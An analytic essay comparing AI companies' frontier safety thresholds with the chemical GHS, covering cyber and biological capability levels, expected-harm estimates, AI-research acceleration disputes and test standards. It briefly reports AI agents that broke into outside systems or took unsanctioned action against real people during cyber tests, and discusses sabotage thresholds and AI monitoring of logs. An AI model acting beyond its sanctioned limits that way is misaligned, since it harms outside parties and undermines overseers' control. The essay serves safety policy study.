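OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, according to The Decoder. For weapons and cyberattacks, these safeguards include security controls and, if outsiders will use the model, protection against misuse. The 2025 framework was much less specific about Critical models, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to them.

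OpenAI had to do so in August 2026, when Astra approached the Critical threshold and another unreleased model broke into outside systems during testing. The company tightened its controls on research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

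Anthropic has moved away from fixed consequences for crossing a threshold. In its first policy, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to on its own. Once it crosses the AI research threshold, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

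Anthropic's response to a dangerous model can therefore depend on how advanced its competitors are. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI also considers other developers when assessing risk, and that Google DeepMind considers its own measures effective for society only if others offer similar protection. AI developers may need to keep categories separate from safeguards, as the GHS does, because their disagreements about safeguards are partly about how to respond to one another.

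### Other developers

Some companies' thresholds don't measure a model's capability alone. In its 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The result depends on what else is available, so a model could fall below the threshold simply because a competitor had released an equally dangerous one. In August 2025, xAI set a limit under which its models should answer fewer than one in twenty forbidden requests. This limit is admirably concrete, but it measures the safeguard, so a model capable of explaining how to make nerve gas would pass if it reliably refused to do so.

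None of the twelve frameworks came from a company in mainland China. The closest Chinese counterpart is probably the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI. It covers cyberattacks and biological threats, among other dangers. It has two levels, "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. It is a proposal for developers to adopt, so it doesn't show where DeepSeek or Alibaba would set their own thresholds.

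### Legal triggers

Laws use simpler thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore exceeds the EU threshold but not the two American ones.

Legislators could remove this difference by changing a number, as the chemical negotiators did when they chose 300. But computing power is a poor indicator of what a model can do. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a model's risk is unacceptable. The laws mostly use it to decide which developers have extra duties.

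The two American laws also define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its policy for something much larger, such as a threat to human existence, and handles the legal definition in separate documents. It compares new weapons to COVID-19, which has more than seven million reported deaths, more than 140,000 times California's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured.

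Computing power and death tolls don't show which abilities make a model dangerous, and the laws largely leave companies to decide that. Developers can comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code lists risks the framework must cover, including weapons and cyberattacks, but companies define their own risk levels for each.

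California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague, since precise commitments are easier to violate.

### The dispute over AI research in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 two leading developers gave very different accounts of how much AI was speeding up their research. The case shows how hard it is to compare thresholds even when the companies measure roughly the same thing.

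Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, just under its threshold. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version that the acceleration might plausibly have exceeded 2, although the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

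METR also made its own assessment, for which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

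The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, a condition AP (2026) omitted when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

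On November 10 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the documentation covered a single model, while the declaration was about where the company's research is heading.

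Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up that autumn. The two companies differ partly on the facts, but their reports don't necessarily contradict each other, since Anthropic may have sped up while Google DeepMind did not. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4. The companies may also have measured progress differently, which would explain some of the gap.

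The criteria differ as well. Suppose all three companies measured the same thing and found that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before:

| Threshold | What it requires | Result at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, observed pace | Double, with automation a plausible major cause | Narrowly missed |
| Anthropic, expected pace | The same, but forecast | Met if the company expects a further rise |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Unclear |
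| OpenAI Critical | A new generation in one-fifth of the time | Far from met |

This resembles the case of the substance with an LD50 of 257, which was "toxic" in one country and "harmful" in another. Better measurements could settle whether the true figure is 1.9 or 1.4, but not whether a forecast should count. Anthropic has a good argument for counting forecasts. Benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research has happened, so a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast without seeing the evidence for it.

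The choice of baseline matters just as much. If a lab's index rises by 10 points in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, its pace in 2026 is double that of 2024 but only 43% faster than that of 2025. Anthropic partly guards against this ambiguity by comparing the current pace with the fastest pace it sustained without much help from AI, but someone still has to decide when AI's help became significant.

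### Which thresholds could be aligned

The computing thresholds would be the easiest to align but the least useful. Among the capability thresholds, Anterola and colleagues are most optimistic about those for AI research. They think a minimum based on the pace of progress would cover all three companies' wording. The autumn dispute suggests that this would work only if the companies also agreed on an index, a baseline and whether forecasts count. They might have to change the index often. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

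OpenAI's High cybersecurity threshold and Google DeepMind's only cybersecurity threshold describe roughly the same danger. Aligning them would require a way to convert an ability into expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues attempt using their own estimates. The biological thresholds are already worded similarly, at least for beginners and known weapons, but the same researchers found too little evidence to support a common number. Agreeing on how to describe a beginner and which baseline year to use would be a more realistic start.

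Several thresholds have no counterpart at the other companies. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has a threshold equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, which Astra reached. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that manipulate people on a large scale. The EU's Code also lists this danger, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not track it in this way. A missing threshold does not have to prevent an agreement, since countries can adopt the GHS without adopting every hazard class.

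Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, would be harder to fit into a shared classification. It applies to systems that are capable of sabotage, have access to sensitive assets and do work that people rely on heavily. The threshold therefore combines hazard with exposure, so the same model could meet it inside an AI company but not in a travel agency. A shared classification could include the capacity for sabotage, but it would have to leave access and reliance to a separate risk assessment.

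## Drawing common categories for AI capabilities

Anthropic's sabotage threshold combines what a model can do with where it is used, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold includes the harm that would follow. Anyone drawing up common categories has to decide whether to allow such combinations. Categories modeled on the GHS would grade a model only by what it can do, while the alternative is to grade it by the harm expected from its release.

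### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Some industries grade risks by expected harm. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected these examples and considered how AI companies might use similar limits.

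They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first state how much harm it accepts and how likely that harm may be. It would then work out how a model's abilities could cause the harm, and estimate the ability level at which the risk becomes too high without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it when deciding whether to release them.

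Suppose the limit is one extra death a year from some kind of attack, ten groups attempt the attack each year, and a success kills 1,000 people. A model would reach that limit by raising each group's chance of success by just 0.01 percentage points, which adds one death a year on average (10 × 0.0001 × 1,000). No practical test could detect such a small improvement, so whoever sets the capability threshold would still need a good deal of judgment to get from the accepted risk to a test score.

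Koessler and colleagues still see several advantages in starting from risk. Society cares about risk, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. The risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on the smaller one. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

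Koessler and colleagues object to relying on risk thresholds mainly because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

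Harmonization is also difficult because regulators disagree widely about acceptable risk, even in mature industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. The European and American limits for "toxic" differed by only a factor of 2.5, and reaching a compromise still took years.

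Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues showed weak support for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, averaging 0.54 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents from the private sector, about a fifth of the total, averaged −0.08, and the rest averaged 0.70. The average was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on release.

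### Calculating expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried in July 2026 to turn the companies' thresholds into common minimums, which they call floors. Every company would have to respect a floor but could set a stricter threshold of its own. For deliberate misuse they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

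They calculate this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. The total is the sum over all kinds of attack.

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks. Their baseline for damage without AI is $500 billion a year, an estimate of global cybercrime damage that Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti published in early 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on victim surveys in Britain and the United States and on worldwide security spending. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many never report, so Anterola and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound. Because the $500 billion estimate dates from 2026, it presumably includes some crimes that AI assisted.

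They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the disruption of a whole country. Phishing accounts for 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. They then assumed that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of those would succeed:

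16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

This leaves the original 80 million attempts unchanged. If the model also raised their success rate from 10% to 12%, phishing would cost another $16 billion.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each. The model adds 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, adding $12 billion in costs. Across all ten kinds of attack, the model adds $67.9 billion a year in costs.

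Ordinary crime such as phishing, simple malware, fraudulent business emails and ransomware against small firms accounts for 73% of this total. The same calculation gives $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, a somewhat weaker OpenAI model, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes an attack on a simulated company network. The method therefore barely separates models that differ greatly in the ability that most worries security experts, and all three would exceed a limit of $1 billion.

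### The multiplier for release conditions

The $67.9 billion estimate is for a model that anyone can use through a public interface. For other releases, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by 2 if the weights are open, so that anyone can download and modify them, and by 0.45 to 0.6, depending on the attacker, if the public interface has safety filters. When only vetted users have access, the factor is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, and 0.09 for the most capable state attackers, who could pose as legitimate customers. The factor is close to zero for internal use.

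The method can also run backward, from an acceptable level of harm to the safeguards needed. For a limit of $1 billion a year, the largest acceptable factor is

1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015

A company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows, or to about 0.7% for a limit of $500 million. Anterola and colleagues present these as targets for auditors, who would have to check how often false identities get through, how easily users get around the model's refusals, and how well the company protects its accounts and weights.

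Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion figure from the California and New York laws and use it only as a rough reference point. In the laws, it applies to damage from a single incident, while the estimate is a total for a year of mostly small crimes.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The $500 billion baseline comes from outside research, and the 60% success rate against large companies comes from tests on a simulated network. Nearly everything else is the researchers' judgment, as they acknowledge. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also chose the increases in attempts, most of the success rates, and all of the release multipliers, for which they cite no sources.

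A second calculation in the same paper shows how uncertain the success rates are. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack on a company network gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues report the discrepancy but do not resolve it.

They also assume that AI does nothing for defenders. That is doubtful for phishing and simple malware, where automated defenses are already widespread. But even if defensive AI canceled all the added harm from ordinary crime, $18.25 billion would remain.

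The conclusion that public access exceeds $1 billion a year is fairly secure within the model, since the estimate would have to be 68 times too high to change it. The conclusion that vetted users stay below that limit is much weaker, because they add $0.32 billion a year at the central baseline, and multipliers a little over three times larger would push them past it. Without audits, nobody knows whether the multipliers are that far off.

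### A ladder of cyber levels

Alongside the calculation, Anterola and colleagues propose a scale of abilities that runs from helping with multi-step attacks, through finding software flaws independently, to breaking into well-protected targets without human help. A model reaches the lowest level when it can complete an entire attack on a standard simulated company network, under a fixed test setup and computing budget.

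The shared floor is set at "any success at all" rather than a limit such as 5% because it is easier to defend. No model before 2026 had completed the simulated attack, so the first success marked a real change, whereas a 5% limit would need a reason for choosing 5% over 4% or 10%. In April 2026 both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded. OpenAI rated its model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required no response to Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger of the two models. A shared floor would have required both companies to act.

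The upper levels need more work. TitanCA, a group of AI agents, found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anterola and colleagues judge that it had reached the level for finding flaws but not the one for breaking into well-protected targets. Skill at finding flaws and skill at carrying out attacks can improve at different speeds, so the researchers want to track them separately. They also use success on the simulated network both as the lowest level and, later, as the measure of complete attacks. Anyone drafting a common classification would have to choose one of these uses or replace the single scale with two hazard classes.

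The ability alone triggers the lowest rung, and Anterola and colleagues write that this rung would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. They use expected harm to explain why the ability matters and which releases need scrutiny.

### Why biology has no floor yet

Anterola and colleagues could not set a similar floor for biological weapons. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can check their estimates against the record. Experts can also estimate how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks, how often the attacks succeed and how many people they kill, but there have been too few attacks to test those estimates.

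Test scores are also hard to interpret because an attack has several stages, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. If attackers already complete the planning stage 80% of the time, perfect advice on planning multiplies the overall chance by at most 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). Existing tests mostly measure knowledge of planning, while the stages that currently stop attackers involve materials and laboratory skill.

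Those obstacles are only partly reassuring. Some stages have alternative routes, and if three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Automated laboratories and AI design tools are also making the practical stages easier.

There is not yet a test that covers the whole process, has been checked by several organizations, and leaves room for models to improve. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest. In these, Claude Opus 4 improved raw scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

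Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a floor would look like once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and the uncertainty in them. The floor would apply if the model multiplied the chance of success by more than a fixed factor, perhaps 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, and if most of the help came at the stages that now hold attackers back. This is a reasonable research plan, but nobody could use it to classify a model today.

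The biological analysis measures harm in casualties, and the cyber analysis measures it in dollars. Anterola and colleagues avoided converting one into the other because that would require putting a price on a life. Their choice is understandable, but it gives up the common unit that was one of the main reasons for using expected harm.

### Rate of progress for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues replaced expected harm with the pace of progress as their measure. Faster research could worsen almost every other danger, so there is no single path from the capability to the damage, and there is no historical precedent. They set the floor at a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

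They chose these numbers because they reconcile two companies' thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal pace, which over a year produces 12 extra months of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the normal pace for "several months". If that means three, the extra progress is

(5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months

Google DeepMind's threshold, "substantially" faster progress, is vague enough to fit.

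An index that combines many benchmarks measures the pace. On Anthropic's version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier Claude models was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of 5 times.

Outsiders can calculate this floor from published scores, without guessing about criminals. But it lags, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help. It also doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress may call for more safeguards whatever its cause. That is true, but the category would then measure progress in general rather than the ability to automate research.

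### One model, graded both ways

Anterola and colleagues consider release conditions essential to judging any model, whereas the GHS leaves exposure out of classification. The table applies both approaches to Claude Mythos Preview. The harm estimates come from Anterola and colleagues. The hazard category and safeguards are illustrative and assume a scale on which Category 1 matches OpenAI's Critical threshold and Category 2 matches its High threshold.

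| Release condition | Added harm per year | Verdict with a $1 billion limit | Hazard category | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | Too high | 2 | Delay publication until defenders have prepared |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | Too high | 2 | Add filters and monitor accounts |
| Public access with filters | $39.3 billion | Too high | 2 | Restrict cyber tasks to vetted users |
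| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | Acceptable | 2 | Check identities and keep logs |
| Internal use | Under $0.01 billion | Acceptable | 2 | Protect the weights and limit staff access |

A category alone does not settle whether to release the model, so the expected-harm verdict is more useful for that decision. It also requires a company to show that its checks on users work. With only a category and a list of safeguards, a company could meet the requirement to check identities by asking for an email address.

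But the model could become unacceptable without changing at all. If someone stole its weights and published them, the estimated harm would rise more than 400-fold, from $0.32 billion to $135.8 billion, which is above the acceptable level. With a Category 2 label, everyone would have known from the start that the weights needed protection.

A single category is also easier to agree on, for both AI and chemicals. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, separate thresholds for open models were among the most disputed ideas, with an average response of −0.42 from private-sector respondents and 0.52 from others. If categories measure only ability, both groups can use the same ones while still disagreeing about open weights.

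The GHS takes some account of exposure. Once a chemical is classified, authorities may consider the likelihood of harm when they decide what information a particular product or use requires. An annex explains how to label consumer products according to the likelihood of injury. AI classification could follow the same order, assessing ability first and release conditions second. The calculations by Anterola and colleagues would then help in choosing safeguards.

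One part of their argument fits this order less well. Publishing a model's weights gives more people access to it, but also lets them retrain it, remove its refusals and build it into new tools, so the release condition can change what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues recognize this in their multiplier, which combines access, speed, leaks and the chance of escaping detection with a factor for how much of the capability remains. That last factor concerns hazard, while the others concern exposure. A GHS-style classification would have to include it by grading the most capable version of the model that the release allows users to create.

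### How many categories, and where to cut

The GHS has as many categories for acute toxicity as existing systems needed. The negotiators were more flexible about other hazards. For example, OECD's *Harmonised Integrated Classification System for Human Health and Environmental Hazards* (2001) puts substances that destroy skin in a single category, which authorities can divide into up to three subcategories if they need them.

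By the same reasoning, cyberattacks need at least two categories. One would be near OpenAI's High threshold, which roughly matches Google DeepMind's, and the other at OpenAI's Critical level. A milder, optional category could serve as an early warning. The experts in the survey supported multiple tiers of capability thresholds (an average of 0.90), separate thresholds for different abilities (1.06), and international harmonization (1.14).

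Under the GHS, governments can leave out categories only from the mild end. If the same rule applied to AI developers, Google DeepMind could not recognize the High level while ignoring the Critical one. But Anthropic could still leave out the whole class of cyberattacks. That would be a serious gap, so an AI agreement might reasonably make some classes compulsory.

The GHS makes Category 1 the most severe, but AI categories should be numbered upward so that more severe ones can be added later. The GHS's order works for poisons because there is little reason to distinguish among substances that kill in tiny doses. AI models keep improving, so a top category drawn in 2026 could soon contain models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. If that category were Category 1, adding a more severe one above it would mean renumbering the rest, which would make old classifications confusing.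 Category 1 could be split, as the GHS sometimes does with 1A and 1B, but numbering upward would be simpler.

The companies could choose the limits by starting with thresholds they already use, as the chemical negotiators did, or by drawing a line where a new ability first appears, as on the lowest rung of the cyber ladder. Expected harm is less helpful than Koessler and colleagues hoped, at least for now. Even a model that fails the simulated network attack exceeds the $1 billion limit, so that limit cannot be used to separate one capable model from another.

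The chemical negotiators also checked a proposed rule for skin irritation by comparing the share of tested substances it would label with the share labeled under existing systems. According to the OECD document, the new rule's share fell within the existing range. AI developers could run a similar check by applying a proposed limit to twenty or thirty past models. If it covered every model since 2024, or none that any company had considered dangerous, they would know to change it before anyone adopted it.

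### Keeping protection from falling

The GHS negotiators agreed that harmonization should not reduce protection. A shared floor can conflict with that principle, because it has to be weak enough for every company to accept. For example, the floor for AI research requires a fivefold increase in the pace of progress, so a company that doubled its pace for a whole year would cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching the floor. Anterola and colleagues allow companies to keep stricter thresholds, but they also warn that competition pushes companies toward the weakest available standard. International approval would make a weaker standard easier for a company to adopt.

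For the GHS, the OECD negotiators accommodated existing systems by adding categories. They considered any use of different limits, even stricter ones, "contrary to harmonisation". AI research could likewise have one category for doubling the pace of progress and a more severe one for increasing it to five times the current pace. Anthropic would keep its present trigger, and a company that used only the higher threshold could leave out the milder category without changing any limits.

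Biological weapons may need an additional category for the same reason. The floor Anterola and colleagues have in mind concerns mass-casualty attacks, whereas the California and New York laws already cover far smaller ones. A classification with only the higher level would miss models that could contribute to these smaller attacks.

Common categories alone cannot guarantee that protection stays the same, because each AI company chooses the safeguards it attaches to them. In the GHS, a substance in Category 3 for acute oral toxicity gets the same warning wherever that category applies. Two AI companies could put their models in the same category but protect them very differently, and either could weaken its safeguards while switching to the new system. An agreement would therefore need a separate commitment that no company will drop an existing safeguard for a capability merely because that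 capability has a new category.

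## Fixing the test conditions

An LD50 of 250 mg/kg from a Japanese laboratory can determine how a chemical is classified in Canada because people in both countries know how the laboratory measured it. AI capability categories would need the same shared knowledge of test methods, and AI testers have only part of it.

### Test guidelines and mutual acceptance of data

A chemical's classification depends on the tests as well as the criteria, so the United Nations asks for standardized conditions that give reproducible results for the same substance. Each method must also be validated as reliable and relevant for its purpose. For physical hazards such as explosiveness, the GHS names the tests to use. For health and environmental hazards, it accepts any scientifically sound, internationally validated method, which leaves room for new methods that use fewer animals or none.

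Even a validated method may not answer every question. Some tests on isolated eye tissue or cells can show that a substance seriously damages eyes or that it needs no classification, but none of them alone can show that it belongs in the milder irritation category. When a result falls in between, the official reading is "no stand-alone prediction can be made", and the classifier has to look for other data.

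The detailed instructions for health and environmental tests come mostly from the OECD. Its test guidelines describe the methods, and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory operates, including room layout, equipment calibration and record storage. In 1981 the OECD combined the two in a rule called Mutual Acceptance of Data. According to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021), the rule requires a member government to accept safety data from another country if the laboratory followed both the guidelines and the principles. A 1989 decision set out how governments recognize one another's checks on laboratories. The system opened to non-members in 1997, and the OECD lists seven that have fully joined: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

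About 1,000 new chemicals reach the market each year. OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that the guidelines, the acceptance rule and related tools save €309 million a year. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* cites an earlier estimate of €177 million, based on data from 2006 to 2008. The OECD is valuing its own work, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but repeating the same animal study in several countries would almost certainly be expensive.

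Under the rule, governments must accept data but can draw their own conclusions from it, so the GHS negotiators still had to agree on limits.

### Converting results to a standard exposure time

Besides the simple divisors for one-hour inhalation tests, the GHS has formulas that convert results from other exposure times to the standard four hours. For dusts and mists, the formula treats concentration and time as interchangeable, so half the concentration for twice as long has the same effect:

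4-hour value = concentration × hours ÷ 4

The United Nations gives the example of a dust that kills half the test animals at 0.26 milligrams per liter over two hours. The equivalent four-hour value is 0.26 × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.13, which puts the dust in Category 2 (over 0.05, up to 0.5). The conversion does not change the category in this example, but it would for a two-hour result of 0.8, which converts to 0.4 and so moves from Category 3 to Category 2.

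The formula for gases and vapors has an exponent, *n*:

4-hour value = (concentration^*n* × hours ÷ 4)^(1/*n*)

The exponent differs from one chemical to another, and classifiers use 2 unless they have better information. With *n* = 2, the formula halves a one-hour result, just as the simple divisor does. Classifiers normally convert only results from exposures of 30 minutes to 8 hours, which limits any increase in exposure time to a factor of eight.

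### What an AI test has to specify

A capability score applies to a tested configuration, which is the exact combination of weights, scaffolding, tools and computing budget used in the evaluation. Testers usually state the budget in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately keeps some of these conditions modest. In its tests on short hacking tasks, it uses simple scaffolding and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that these limits understate what models can do, but they keep results comparable over time. The drawback is that the test eventually becomes too easy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview succeed on nearly all of the longest tasks even with the token cap. Without it, models do so well that AISI can no longer calculate its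 main measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

Other settings are easier to overlook. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published its first shared guidance in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for example because one has compressed the weights to save money. Testers should also record whether the model's safeguards were on. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, a model's answers vary between runs, so one run is not enough.

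It is difficult to decide whether a test should allow internet access. NAAIMES advises testers to turn it off unless the task needs it, since models sometimes look up the answers. Access can also be unsafe. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. But real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may understate how much a model could help them.

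Elicitation is the hardest condition to standardize, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. NAAIMES therefore separates scoring from prompting. The scoring rules should be the same for every model, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to adapt the prompts and settings to it. A common standard could fix the effort instead of the prompt, for example by giving testers the same number of working days to improve the prompts and settings for each model.

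A tester can also inflate a score by tuning the prompts until they suit the particular questions. To prevent this, NAAIMES suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, roughly 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. That works for a test with hundreds of questions, but it is much harder for large simulated attacks, of which AISI had only two in the spring of 2026.

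### The Last Ones, a simulated company network

Anterola and colleagues use one of those two simulations, The Last Ones, for the lowest level of their cyber scale. The simulated network has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

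The network is an easier target than most real ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that it has no active defenders or defensive software, and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The network's designers also built in a path for the attack. Completing the attack shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but not that it could take over a well-defended one.

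The table gives results with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.25% to 45% |
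| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best model by July 2026 | – | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The intervals are wide because they are based on only ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues put the success rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 below 5%, but a model with a true rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. They count 15 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, ten of which AISI stopped at 10 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model has completed the network with a budget below 30 million tokens, so those ten attempts were very unlikely to succeed and the table excludes them.

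AISI itself reports three completions for GPT-5.5, not two. It counted three completions for Claude Mythos Preview and six for a later version. Two equally good versions would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the later version also completed AISI's second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, so it was probably better.

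Newer models have made completions fairly common. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the network once and that four closed models had already done so, the most capable of them in six or seven out of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the leader at that point, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

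The token budget has a large effect on these results. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off. The gains are presumably in steps completed, since no model finishes the attack with 10 million tokens.

How testers divide the tokens among attempts also matters. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use the same total as one attempt of 100 million, but on this network the ten short attempts would all fail, while the long one might succeed. A standard would therefore have to fix both the token budget per attempt and the number of attempts.

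### Can results be converted between token budgets?

If scores could be converted between budgets as inhalation results can be converted between exposure times, testers could use old results and run cheaper tests. There is some basis for a formula. On hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A tester who knew that number could calculate a score for a larger budget:

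score at large budget = score at small budget + gain per doubling × number of doublings

The gain per doubling of tokens has the same role as the exponent *n* in the formula for gases, but a default value would be much less reliable, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Suppose two models each score 10% with 10 million tokens, but one gains 5 points per doubling and the other gains 10. At 100 million tokens, about 3.3 doublings later, the first would score 27% and the second 43%, a difference that the test at 10 million tokens would not show.

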